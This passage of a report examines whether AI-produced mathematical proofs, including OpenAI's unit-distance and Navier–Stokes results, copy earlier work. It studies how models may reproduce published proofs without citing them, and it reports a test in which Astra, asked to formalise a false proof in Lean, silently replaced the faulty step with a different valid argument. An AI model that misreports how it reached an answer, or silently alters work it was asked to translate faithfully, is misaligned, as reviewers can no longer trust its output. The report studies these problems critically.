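| 7. Use symmetry to simplify the final sum | 1 | 1 | 9 |

All eleven runs began the same way, spending the first 20 to 30% of their tokens identifying an algebraic structure, trying small cases by brute force and relating two ways of counting the solutions. They then split among five broad strategies, and most runs combined two or three.

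Some mistakes also recurred. Three runs guessed the answer by extending a pattern from small cases, and were 6.4%, 6.5% and 6.8% too high. Two others answered zero. One component of the answer is zero, and both runs wrongly concluded from this that no objects met the problem's conditions. The other five wrong answers were programs.

No run could see another, so these repeated mistakes didn't come from the context. They may have come from a similar mistake in the training data. Three runs may also have computed the same small cases and extended them by the same standard method, which would give nearly the same overestimate without copying. While the mathematics is secret, outsiders can't check whether people and unrelated models make these errors too.

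The analysis has other weaknesses. Naskręcki wrote it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and some of the scores don't match the analysis's own record of the steps. It also labels the successful run "Final" and sometimes discusses it separately from the "independent" runs, so the conditions may not have been identical. One success in eleven is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 40%.

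In Washington University in St. Louis' *The Infinite Monkeys Aren't Random Anymore*, a mathematician describes asking a public model to solve an open problem. The model summarised the known results and noted that nobody had solved it. The mathematician then told the model to skip the literature, propose lemmas and look for where standard methods fail. It kept returning to one reformulation of the problem across several runs. The mathematician couldn't tell whether that idea was promising or a dead end.

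### Open problems that already had answers

Thomas Bloom's website catalogues more than a thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and marks each one as open or solved. A problem can stay marked "open" for years after someone has solved it because nobody has connected the solution to the problem.

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University typed one of these problems into ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then found solutions to nine more problems this way, and partial solutions to another eleven. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems. Tokenfeed reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had only found existing solutions.

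By February 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly by searching the literature. Google's Gemini found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that settled one of them, though the paper's author hadn't realised that it did. Scientific American also reports at least two cases in which a model wrote an original, valid proof with little human help.

Finding an old solution is useful when the model cites its source. If the model writes out the same proof without citing it, users may take the proof for a discovery. Google DeepMind researchers who ran Gemini on Erdős problems have warned of this kind of unintended plagiarism, which resembles the cryptomnesia that psychologists found in people. Because so many of the "open" problems turned out to have published answers, anyone judging a new AI proof of one should consider copying likely, at least until someone has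 searched the literature thoroughly.

### The unit-distance conjecture

One Erdős problem was so famous that a forgotten solution was very unlikely. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly 1 unit apart among n points in the plane. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n pairs, and Erdős showed in 1946 how to get more.

In a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, two points are √1105 apart if the squares of their horizontal and vertical differences add up to 1105. This number is a sum of two squares in four ways: 4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 23² + 24². Each sum gives eight differences, because the two numbers can go in either order and each can be positive or negative. A point deep inside a large grid therefore has 32 others at distance √1105, compared with four at distance 1. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √1105 turns each distance of √1105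 into 1.

Erdős got n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, for some constant C, by using larger numbers with more such sums. The term C/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and most experts believed him.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then refined the argument and showed that δ can be 0.014.

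Sawin is also one of nine mathematicians who checked and explained the proof. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, describes the proof as a generalisation of Erdős's grid. Each grid point (a, b) corresponds to a number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers belong to an algebraic number field, and there are infinitely many other such fields. The degree of a field is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its elements. Erdős's field has degree 2, since specifying a + bi requires both a and b.

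The natural way to generalise the grid is to take more and more points from one other field. Sawin explains that this gives the same bound as Erdős's grid whichever field is chosen, so a mathematician who tried it would see no sign that changing the field could help. The model instead kept the region of points at a fixed size and let the degree of the field grow.

Each element of a suitable field of degree 2f has f coordinates, each of which is a point in a plane.

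1. Take a lattice of elements from the field, and keep those whose coordinates all lie within a fixed distance of the origin. There are at most A^f of them, where A doesn't depend on f.
2. Find many elements of the lattice whose coordinates all have length exactly 1. Adding one of these to another element moves every coordinate by exactly 1 unit.
3. Keep only one coordinate of each element. This gives a set of points in the plane with at least ½B^f unit-distance pairs, where B doesn't depend on f either.

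The field can be chosen so that B is greater than A. The exponent log B / log A then stays above 1 however large f becomes, which disproves the conjecture. In the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues, the exponent is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed exponent above 1 is enough.

Most of the proof's ingredients were already known. To find the elements of length 1, the proof forms a large number M of products of prime ideals, which play the role of prime numbers in these fields, and sorts them into a limited number h of classes. Some class contains at least M/h products, and comparing them yields the required elements. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument in 2007. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in 1964 that suitable sequences of fields exist, and coding theorists had long built lattices from them. Alon and colleagues identify the growing degree of the fields as a new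 ingredient, along with the lemmas that connect these lattices to unit distances.

Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the model's reasoning trace probably shows that it used work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna on sequences of fields. Yet the model's proof contained a weaker version of their argument and took a harder route than necessary. It also used a type of extension based on the number 3, although the type based on 2 is simpler. A model reproducing the most convenient published theorem would probably have avoided this extra work, but one that remembered the theorem imperfectly might have produced the same proof.

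The model also got further than at least one person who had tried a related approach. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using many fields of limited degree, and made no progress. His was an incomplete approach in the sense used here, because it was missing the idea of letting the degree increase. He had considered that idea but put it aside, finding it "very scary" because such constructions are hard to control and often fail.

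OpenAI published an abridged version of the reasoning trace. According to Arul Shankar, the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample, although the literature leaned heavily towards the conjecture being true. The model went quickly through ideas from many areas, then worked out the proof methodically once it reached the crucial idea. At one point it wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." This looks like search rather than recall, though OpenAI chose what to cut, and a trace can be an inaccurate record of how a model reached its answer.

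Timothy Gowers asks how much help an expert would have needed to find the proof. If a hint is k bits long, an expert could in principle try all 2^k possible hints, so Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by something like 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to reconstruct the proof from the hint. His hints for this proof are to look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and try fields of increasing degree while keeping the prime ideals small. He thinks the full list would be fairly short. If so, a patient solver with a broad knowledge of number theory could plausibly have found the proof without any hidden source. But Tsimerman warns that finished proofs always look more obvious than they were.

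Melanie Matchett Wood raises a problem of credit, because the model's paper left out closely related earlier work. If a human had written the paper, she says, mathematicians would assume that the author didn't know that work and had found the ideas independently. They can't assume this of a model that has, in some sense, already read the literature.

### Ten results from Astra

The same problem caused an open dispute in August 2026, when OpenAI published ten mathematical results by an early version of its model Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at about $2,000. OpenAI's staff prepared the manuscripts with the model, which also translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In its original announcement, OpenAI claimed that the main results had seen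 no progress for at least a decade.

One result concerns how densely equal balls can fill a space of d dimensions. Since 1978 the best general upper limit on the density had shrunk roughly like 2^(−0.599d) as d grows. OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, which contains the manuscripts, improves this to 2^(−0.604d). The proof studies functions g(r) that depend only on the distance r from the origin, and applies the Mellin transform,

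Mg(z) = ∫₀^∞ g(r) r^(z−1) dr.

This makes the Fourier transform, another operation in the proof, much easier to handle, because it now only replaces z with d − z and multiplies by a known factor.

Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University had used the Mellin transform for this purpose in a 2016 paper with Henry Cohn. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026), Miller calls the overall result deeply impressive but objects that OpenAI's account of how the ideas came together presents this step as the first new one. He argues that the 2016 paper must have been in the training data, and asks what else could explain the similarity between the passages. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, he accuses the company of systematically disregarding earlier work.

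Copying is plausible here. The paper had been public for ten years, and Miller reports that it was the first Google result for the obvious search terms. But the Mellin transform is a standard tool for problems that involve scaling, so an independent solver could well have used it too. Shared wording or notation that the mathematics doesn't require would be stronger evidence of copying. OpenAI's account of the discovery doesn't settle the question because, as Willison (2026) notes, the model wrote it afterwards by reconstructing the discovery from unpublished reasoning traces.

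Miller also says that OpenAI didn't cite the 2016 paper, but *ThanksNOTgiving*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, reports one citation, for a preliminary step. OpenAI had promised small updates to the manuscripts, so Miller and flyingpenguin may have read different versions.

The second disputed result is about groups, sets whose elements combine according to certain rules, as whole numbers do under addition. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. For more than 25 years nobody had found a group that wasn't sofic, and Astra's proof constructs one.

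According to the Rényi Institute (2026), where Gábor Kun works, the proof builds on earlier research by Kun and Andreas Thom. Kun had shown that, for certain groups, any such approximation splits into well-connected pieces after small changes. He and Thom then proved that an approximation made of a single piece would force strong conditions on related groups. Astra's argument adds a way to match up Kun's separate pieces and extract a single one, so that Kun and Thom's theorem applies. It then produces a group that violates those conditions, which contradicts the assumption that every group is sofic.

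The criticism in this case was of the announcement, since the manuscript names both earlier results as its main inputs. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge told Scientific American that the earlier papers, from 2016 and 2019, showed people had been making progress. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit, and blamed the company's publicity. Thom himself called the new step "creative and at the same time elementary".

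OpenAI replied that it takes responsibility for the results' correctness and is meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. It also changed the wording about a decade without progress. Miller wrote on 16 August that he had still received no answer.

In both cases the earlier ideas were sound, so neither shows a model repeating a failure. The work by Kun and Thom might count as an incomplete approach to the sofic question, and the model took it further. A similar argument about sources followed in September 2026 over OpenAI's claimed result on the equations of fluid flow.

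### First Proof

Eleven mathematicians took ten problems from their own finished but unpublished work so that AI systems would have no earlier answers to copy. They tested the problems on models to make sure the answers weren't already in the training data. On 5 February 2026 they published the set as First Proof and gave anyone with an AI system about a week to solve it.

Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that in the team's own tests, models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. A nearly identical proof of the ninth turned out to exist already. An internet archive had also saved a sketch of a proof for the first problem from the website of the problem's author, Martin Hairer, who had overlooked it.

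The models still couldn't complete Hairer's sketch. So even when a partial solution is on the web, a model may fail to find it, or find it and be unable to use it. Success on the ninth problem is also ambiguous, because the models may have copied the existing proof, or the problem may have been easy enough for several people to solve in the same way.

OpenAI entered ten proofs that its newest internal models had written with feedback from human experts, and believed six were probably correct. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. Scientific American describes most of the submissions as convincing nonsense but doesn't explain how they went wrong, so its account doesn't show whether any followed a known flawed approach.

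No AI proof in the cases above repeats the specific error of a withdrawn or refuted paper. To look for one that does, researchers could pick a problem with a withdrawn proof, run many attempts with a model and count how often the same error appears, then do the same with a model whose training data predates the paper. A higher rate in the newer model would be evidence of copying, unless other differences between the models explained it.

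### Two proofs, three hours apart

In July 2026 two groups of researchers submitted papers within three hours of each other that solved the same problem in quantum cryptography. The problem concerns unclonable encryption, which hides a message in a quantum state so that nobody can split the state into two copies that both become readable once the key is known. Earlier schemes were inefficient or relied on unproven assumptions, and both papers claimed to avoid these drawbacks.

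Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that Seyoon Ragavan of MIT and Amit Sahai of UCLA had heard the question in the same talk earlier that month. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ragavan let it work for two hours at a time and redirected it when necessary. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth used a system built at UCLA to help models develop and criticise possible solutions. Both papers credit the model with the core ideas.

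The groups worked separately, and neither could have read the other's finished paper. But both solutions came from the same weights, so they aren't independent in the way two human discoveries would be. An unusual construction shared by both proofs may only reflect the model's tendencies, while substantive differences would show that the model could reach the result in more than one way. Either way, the coincidence wouldn't show whether the model had learned the central idea from an earlier paper.

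Ragavan may also have steered the model away from approaches he recognised as dead ends, since he had tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier. Measuring this would require running the model on the same question without his guidance.

### The failed runs that nobody sees

Published proofs are a poor guide to how often models repeat failed approaches, because a refuted approach can't yield a valid proof. Suppose a model attempts an open problem 100 times. In 60 attempts it tries an approach that mathematicians have already refuted, in 39 it fails in some other way, and in one it finds a valid proof. If the developer publishes only that proof, readers won't see the 60 repeats.

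Selection also makes success look more reliable than it is. A model that solves a problem in one of every eleven runs on average has a 65% chance of at least one success in eleven runs and a 99% chance in fifty.

Developers seem to select which results they report. OpenAI found the unit-distance proof while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems, but didn't report in its announcement how many the model failed to solve. An automatic grader screened the output before any person read it. The mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis argues that nobody builds a grader for a process that produces one answer, so OpenAI probably sampled many attempts and discarded most of them. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computation, which is more informative than a single success. For the ten Astra results, Willison points out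 that the company didn't report how many problems it had spent money on without solving.

Wood also writes that the unit-distance result doesn't show all the times an AI system claimed to have a proof and was wrong. A developer could supply this information by releasing failed runs along with successful ones and noting which approach each run tried. Naskręcki's analysis of ten failures is a small start, but because the mathematics is secret, nobody can compare the failed approaches with those people have already tried.

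## The Navier–Stokes proof and the question of its source

The quarrel over Astra's sphere-packing result concerned a paper that had been public for ten years. A month later OpenAI announced a much bigger result, and this time some of the suspected source material was unpublished. Two mathematicians had been working on closely related problems using OpenAI's tools, and OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour about them.

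### Can a moving fluid break down?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u of a fluid changes over time:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. On the right, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

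Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time, as Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* explains, but nobody could show that it stays smooth forever. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B hold that every smooth flow stays smooth without an outside force, either in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats (B). Statements C and D hold that a flow can break down in those two settings, and they allow an outside force if it is smooth, meaning that it has derivatives of every order.

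With an outside force f, it is easy to write down a flow that blows up. Any flow that speeds up without limit satisfies the equation if f is defined as whatever is left over when the flow is put into it, but f usually becomes infinite too. The hard part is finding a flow for which the equation's other terms grow without bound but cancel so precisely that f is smooth.

### A programme that fell short

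Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa made partial progress. Most of their colleagues relied on computer simulations. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the pair instead built solutions by hand from an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer is a much finer ripple than the one before, and the flow from the earlier layers amplifies it.

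Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026), in *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing*, describe the mechanism for a simpler equation, which governs fluid seeping through a porous material such as sand. Near the centre, each new ripple in the fluid's density has roughly the form

λ^(β−1) sin(λX),

where X measures position along the ripple, λ is its frequency and β is a small positive number. The ripple's height is λ^(β−1), while its steepest slope is about λ^β. If λ is 10¹⁶ and β is 1/8, the ripple is only 10⁻¹⁴ high but has a slope of 100. Along the sequence the heights shrink towards zero and the slopes grow without limit. Infinitely many layers appear before a fixed time, so at that time the slope is infinite although the density itself stays finite.

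Each layer leaves a small error in the equation, which the outside force has to make up for. Each error can be smooth even if their infinite sum is not. In *Blow-up for the incompressible 3D-Euler equations with uniform C^(1,½−ε) ∩ L² force* (2023), Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa obtained a blowup of the Euler equations, but with a rough force. The superscript in the title means that the force has a first derivative, which may vary about as abruptly as √x does near zero, so a second derivative need not exist. The prize requires a force with derivatives of every order. In 2024 they obtained a blowup for the porous-media equation with a force that was smooth in space. They expected that it could also be made smooth in time, but didn't prove it.

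Their programme was an incomplete approach in the sense used here, because nobody had shown that it couldn't reach the prize conditions. A person or model that took it up in 2026 was continuing unfinished work, as Perelman did with Hamilton's work on Ricci flow.

### Making the force smooth

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, set out to complete the programme in a private collaboration, with extensive help from language models. In their porous-media paper with Matei Coiculescu, they distinguish what they borrowed from what they added. The layers, the way the flow carries and amplifies them, and the link between a ripple's height and its frequency all come from the earlier work. Their additions include filtering out the highest frequencies of the existing layers before adding the next one, and controlling derivatives in time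 and space together.

In their proof, the force each new layer requires is at most λ^(−1/4), and so are its derivatives up to an order of about 1/(4β) − 10. When β = 1/80, the bound covers ten derivatives. As β shrinks towards zero along the sequence, the bound eventually covers every derivative, so the total force is smooth. The frequency λ grows fast enough that the slopes λ^β still grow without bound.

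Alpöge and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to identify the key elements of the earlier proof and reproduce it. Claude's first version of the new result was too complicated and followed the structure of the earlier proof more closely than the final paper does. The three mathematicians then simplified it, partly using their own ideas. This is a documented case of a model building on a prior attempt, although nobody tested what Claude would have done without the earlier proof.

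### From August to 8 September

The August dates below are Buckmaster's, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives those for the company's own work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Alpöge and Buckmaster obtain blowups with a smooth force for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, which describe flows driven by buoyancy |
| 22 August | They verify the Euler proof in Lean |
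| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that someone has solved two Millennium Prize problems, and sets agents to work on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish a Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first agents started |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean version and speaks to Buckmaster |
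| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge release their porous-media, Boussinesq and Euler results |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces proofs of statements C and D |

The agents could run code and read a cached copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them first solved the Euler problem, with no outside force acting on the fluid, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. OpenAI's staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups in new prompts.

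### The forced route

OpenAI's proof has two possible sources. One is the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which both teams relied on heavily, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI's agents could have read those papers in the cache, and the model had probably trained on them. The other is the unpublished work of Alpöge and Buckmaster. They released their drafts two days after OpenAI's agents finished, so OpenAI could only have learned from it privately.

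The word "forced" first made Buckmaster suspicious. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes him as saying that "almost nobody" was working on that approach. He also doubted that a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. OpenAI replies that it gave all four official versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, including the two that allow a force.

This reply explains the use of a force quite well. A force of zero counts as smooth, so a blowup without a force would also prove statement C. Allowing other forces can only make the task easier, so a group asked to prove C has an obvious reason to try them. The choice of method is better evidence of the proof's source, because nothing in the official statement suggests it, but the method had already been published. Few mathematicians were using it, though this is weak evidence about models, which can draw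 on an unpopular paper as easily as on a popular one.

The rumour may have helped even if it contained no mathematics. OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour prompted the whole effort, and someone who believes a problem has just been solved will spend more on it. The prompts could help to show whether anyone also passed on technical details. Buckmaster recalls being told at first that the model had simply received the problem statement, and learning only later in the conversation that a team had tried several things. OpenAI says it offered him and Alpöge a look at all its prompts.

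### The drafts in Codex

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether the model had access to those sessions or had trained on them, and that OpenAI told him it didn't look up user data but did not answer his question about training.

In its announcement, OpenAI said that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release, and that no specific user data was accessed to solve the problem. It added that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. De-identification protects users' privacy by removing names and similar details, but a mathematical argument is just as useful to a model without its author's name.

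A day later the company made a stronger claim, telling the New York Times that none of Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could "have influenced the system in any way, including training," according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Those two months began in early July, so the statement covers the August breakthroughs but not the earlier months of the project. It also mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, although Alpöge worked on the same drafts. OpenAI may well have checked its records between the two statements, but outsiders can't verify either statement.

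Buckmaster did not claim that OpenAI had copied his work. Smithsonian Magazine quotes him as writing, "I do not know whether our data was used," and "I am not accusing anyone of anything." He had not seen OpenAI's proof when he wrote this. Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, called the allegations in Buckmaster's statement "false and inflammatory".

### How different are the proofs?

OpenAI argues that its proofs "differ significantly" from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, and that its Euler result is a different theorem because it needs no outside force. Bubeck said in a press briefing that the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. But Scientific American also reports that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

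An Euler blowup without a force is the stronger result, so the model can't have obtained it just by transcribing a proof that needs one. It could still have started from such a proof and improved it. *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing* (Zheng, 2026) explains a construction that matches OpenAI's announced theorem. It adds oscillating layers one at a time, and the flow solves the Euler equations exactly after each addition. This is the general plan of the Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa programme. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay that traces the programme's history, notes that the programme had already included an Euler blowup without a force, though from rougher starting data. The published papers could therefore account for the layers in OpenAI's proof without the unpublished drafts.

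Lei and Ren (2026) rewrote part of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof to make it readable in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, and claim no new mathematics. The proof begins with a vortex that keeps roughly the same shape while it shrinks and speeds up. This flow satisfies the equation only approximately, and part of the error is too large to treat as a smooth force, so the proof adds rapidly oscillating pulses that cancel that part. The rest of the error vanishes faster than any power of the time remaining before the blowup.

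On this description, a single vortex produces the blowup and the oscillating pulses correct the error, whereas in the porous-media proof an infinite series of ripples produces the blowup. The companion paper on the pulses, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), cites both the published programme and the Alpöge–Buckmaster manuscripts. But it appeared after all of them, so its references don't show what OpenAI's agents had used.

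The best evidence of copying from the drafts would be a shared mistake or pointless detour that doesn't appear in the published papers. Nobody seems to have reported one by late November 2026. Even a shared oddity might not be evidence of copying, because Alpöge and Buckmaster wrote much of their 245 pages with Claude and Codex. OpenAI's models were used for both sets of manuscripts and might have introduced the same oddity into each.

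### A written proof and a different Lean proof

OpenAI released a Lean version of its proof along with the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of the two and found that they don't match. One mismatch is in a lemma about a function F on a torus, a surface on which both directions loop back on themselves. The lemma reverses a derivative taken in a fixed direction. The written paper bounds the first m derivatives of the result using m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean version uses m + 5. The bounds differ because each version sums the function's component waves with a different convergent series.

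That discrepancy may be harmless, since F has derivatives of every order. The second is more substantial, because the Lean proof reaches a different inequality by a different argument when it bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. The written proof's bound depends only on the size of a velocity difference, while the Lean proof's bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies in space.

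Bastounis and colleagues show how such mismatches arise with a much simpler example. They gave Astra a false proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1,

and asked for a Lean version. The false proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which can't be right, because at x = 0 that gives −1 instead of 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². A model that revises its code until Lean accepts it has every incentive to replace a faulty step, and Lean doesn't check whether the new argument matches the old one.

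The Lean version is therefore the wrong place to look for shared errors, because the translation could have removed any mistake the written proof might have inherited from an earlier draft. OpenAI also used different models for the two versions, its newer internal model for the original proof and Astra for the Lean translation.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Some of the study's figures show Astra's output agreeing that a passage is mistranslated when the prompt already included that claim, which is weak evidence by itself. The line-by-line comparisons of the formulas are much stronger evidence.

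### What the laboratories have disclosed

*The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement describes the groups of agents, but the company's papers don't describe a method of discovery. In *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an anonymous Belgian mathematician objects that the manuscript lists "OpenAI" as its only author. Readers can't tell from that byline who proposed the strategy or what the staff and the agents each contributed.

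At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, many mathematicians criticised AI companies for keeping details of their results secret. OpenAI had just announced a result on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, but withheld the 1,147-page written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists accepted the result on 10 November and published the Lean code, but not the written proof. This proof too builds on an unfinished programme, which Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

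Secrecy about training data may also change how mathematicians work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the central issue as whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. If they can't, they will have to keep their drafts out of the best available software or risk a competitor learning from them.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blowup without outside force. That would disprove statement A and is stronger than OpenAI's result. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released. The paper doesn't help settle the September dispute, because by November the pair could read OpenAI's proof.

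OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the prompts, agent messages or training records from the September effort. The table lists the records needed to test each explanation of why the effort's proofs resemble earlier work.

| Possible explanation | Records that would test it |
|---|---|
| The agents read the published papers during the run | A log of every page they opened, with times |
| The model had learned the method from the published papers | The list of its training documents, and attempts by a model trained without those papers |
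| OpenAI's staff suggested the method | All prompts, including the ones that Codex wrote to pass ideas between groups |
| The model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions | Records of which user data entered each stage of training, and attempts by a version of the model from before the project |
| The agents found the method by their own search | The full messages of all groups, including those that failed, showing where each idea first appeared |

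More than one explanation may be true. For example, the agents might have taken the idea of layers from a published paper and found the shrinking vortex themselves.

The most direct experiment would be to run the agents again without the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa in the cache. Bubeck puts the cost of the original effort at several million dollars, and Willison calculates that its 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. Because the test would need many runs, it would be better to start with the Euler problem, which took about 100 agents 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI could also stop each run once the agents settled on a plan, then count how often they chose layers with and without the papers.

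## Research ideas and laboratory discoveries

Unfinished work in mathematics, such as the programme behind the Navier–Stokes dispute, often leaves papers that others can read, whereas a failed experiment may leave only a page in a laboratory notebook.

### Failures that leave no record

In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what medical journals had published. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, journals published 3 as failures, presented 11 as successes and left out 22. Someone who read only the journals would have counted 48 successes in 51 trials (94%), while the FDA counted 38 in 74 (51%).

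A language model learns about experiments largely from published text, so its knowledge has the same gaps. If a journal presents a failed approach as a success, a model that repeats it is copying a failure that the text didn't identify as one. If nobody published the attempt, the model can't have copied it.

Suppose a chemist tries a reaction under conditions that worked for a similar pair of compounds, gets no product and records the failure in an unpublished notebook. If a model later proposes the same reaction, it has probably misapplied a strategy by generalising from the published success, as the chemist did. A removal test on the failed attempt would be pointless, but removing the published success might change the proposal. Only someone with access to the notebook could identify the repeat, because a literature search wouldn't find the failed attempt.

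Old notebooks are valuable for this reason. In 2016 chemists at Haverford College reported training a machine-learning program (not a language model) on their laboratory's archive, including its failed reactions. The conditions it recommended for making new crystals worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that experienced chemists chose. Because the program was compared only with people, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the failed reactions.

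### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it publicly records the failure. But the notice is often on a separate page, and older copies of the paper carry no warning, so a model can train on the paper without connecting it to the retraction.

In 2025, Mike Thelwall and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 217 widely discussed papers that had been retracted or had other serious problems. They asked the model to assess the quality of each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers scored fairly high. The researchers then asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from the retracted papers was true. About two-thirds of the answers were positive.

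The model clearly failed to link the papers to their retractions, but it could have agreed with the claims because they were plausible, without having trained on the papers. Some of the claims may also be true, since journals retract papers for plagiarism and faked peer review as well as for wrong results. Testing the model on equally plausible false claims that nobody had published would show how often it agrees with a claim just because it is plausible.

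Search tools can make the same mistake when they retrieve discredited papers. In 2025 MIT Technology Review asked several AI research assistants questions based on 21 retracted medical-imaging papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without a warning. Consensus cited only 5 after it added better retraction data, but such data can filter out only the failures that someone has recorded.

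Researchers would need an archive of unpublished failures to measure how often models propose experiments that have already failed in private. A drug company could ask a model for new uses for its old compounds, then count the suggestions that its own unpublished trials had ruled out. It would also need suggestions from outside experts, because companies run trials that they expect to work, and well-informed people would propose many of the same failures. If 30% of the model's suggestions and 30% of the experts' had already failed, shared reasoning would be the likely cause.

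### Proposals that match published work

Developers have built systems that write research proposals. In one large experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford, experts rated a model's proposals as more novel than those written by people. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts to assume that model-written proposals were plagiarised and to look for the sources.

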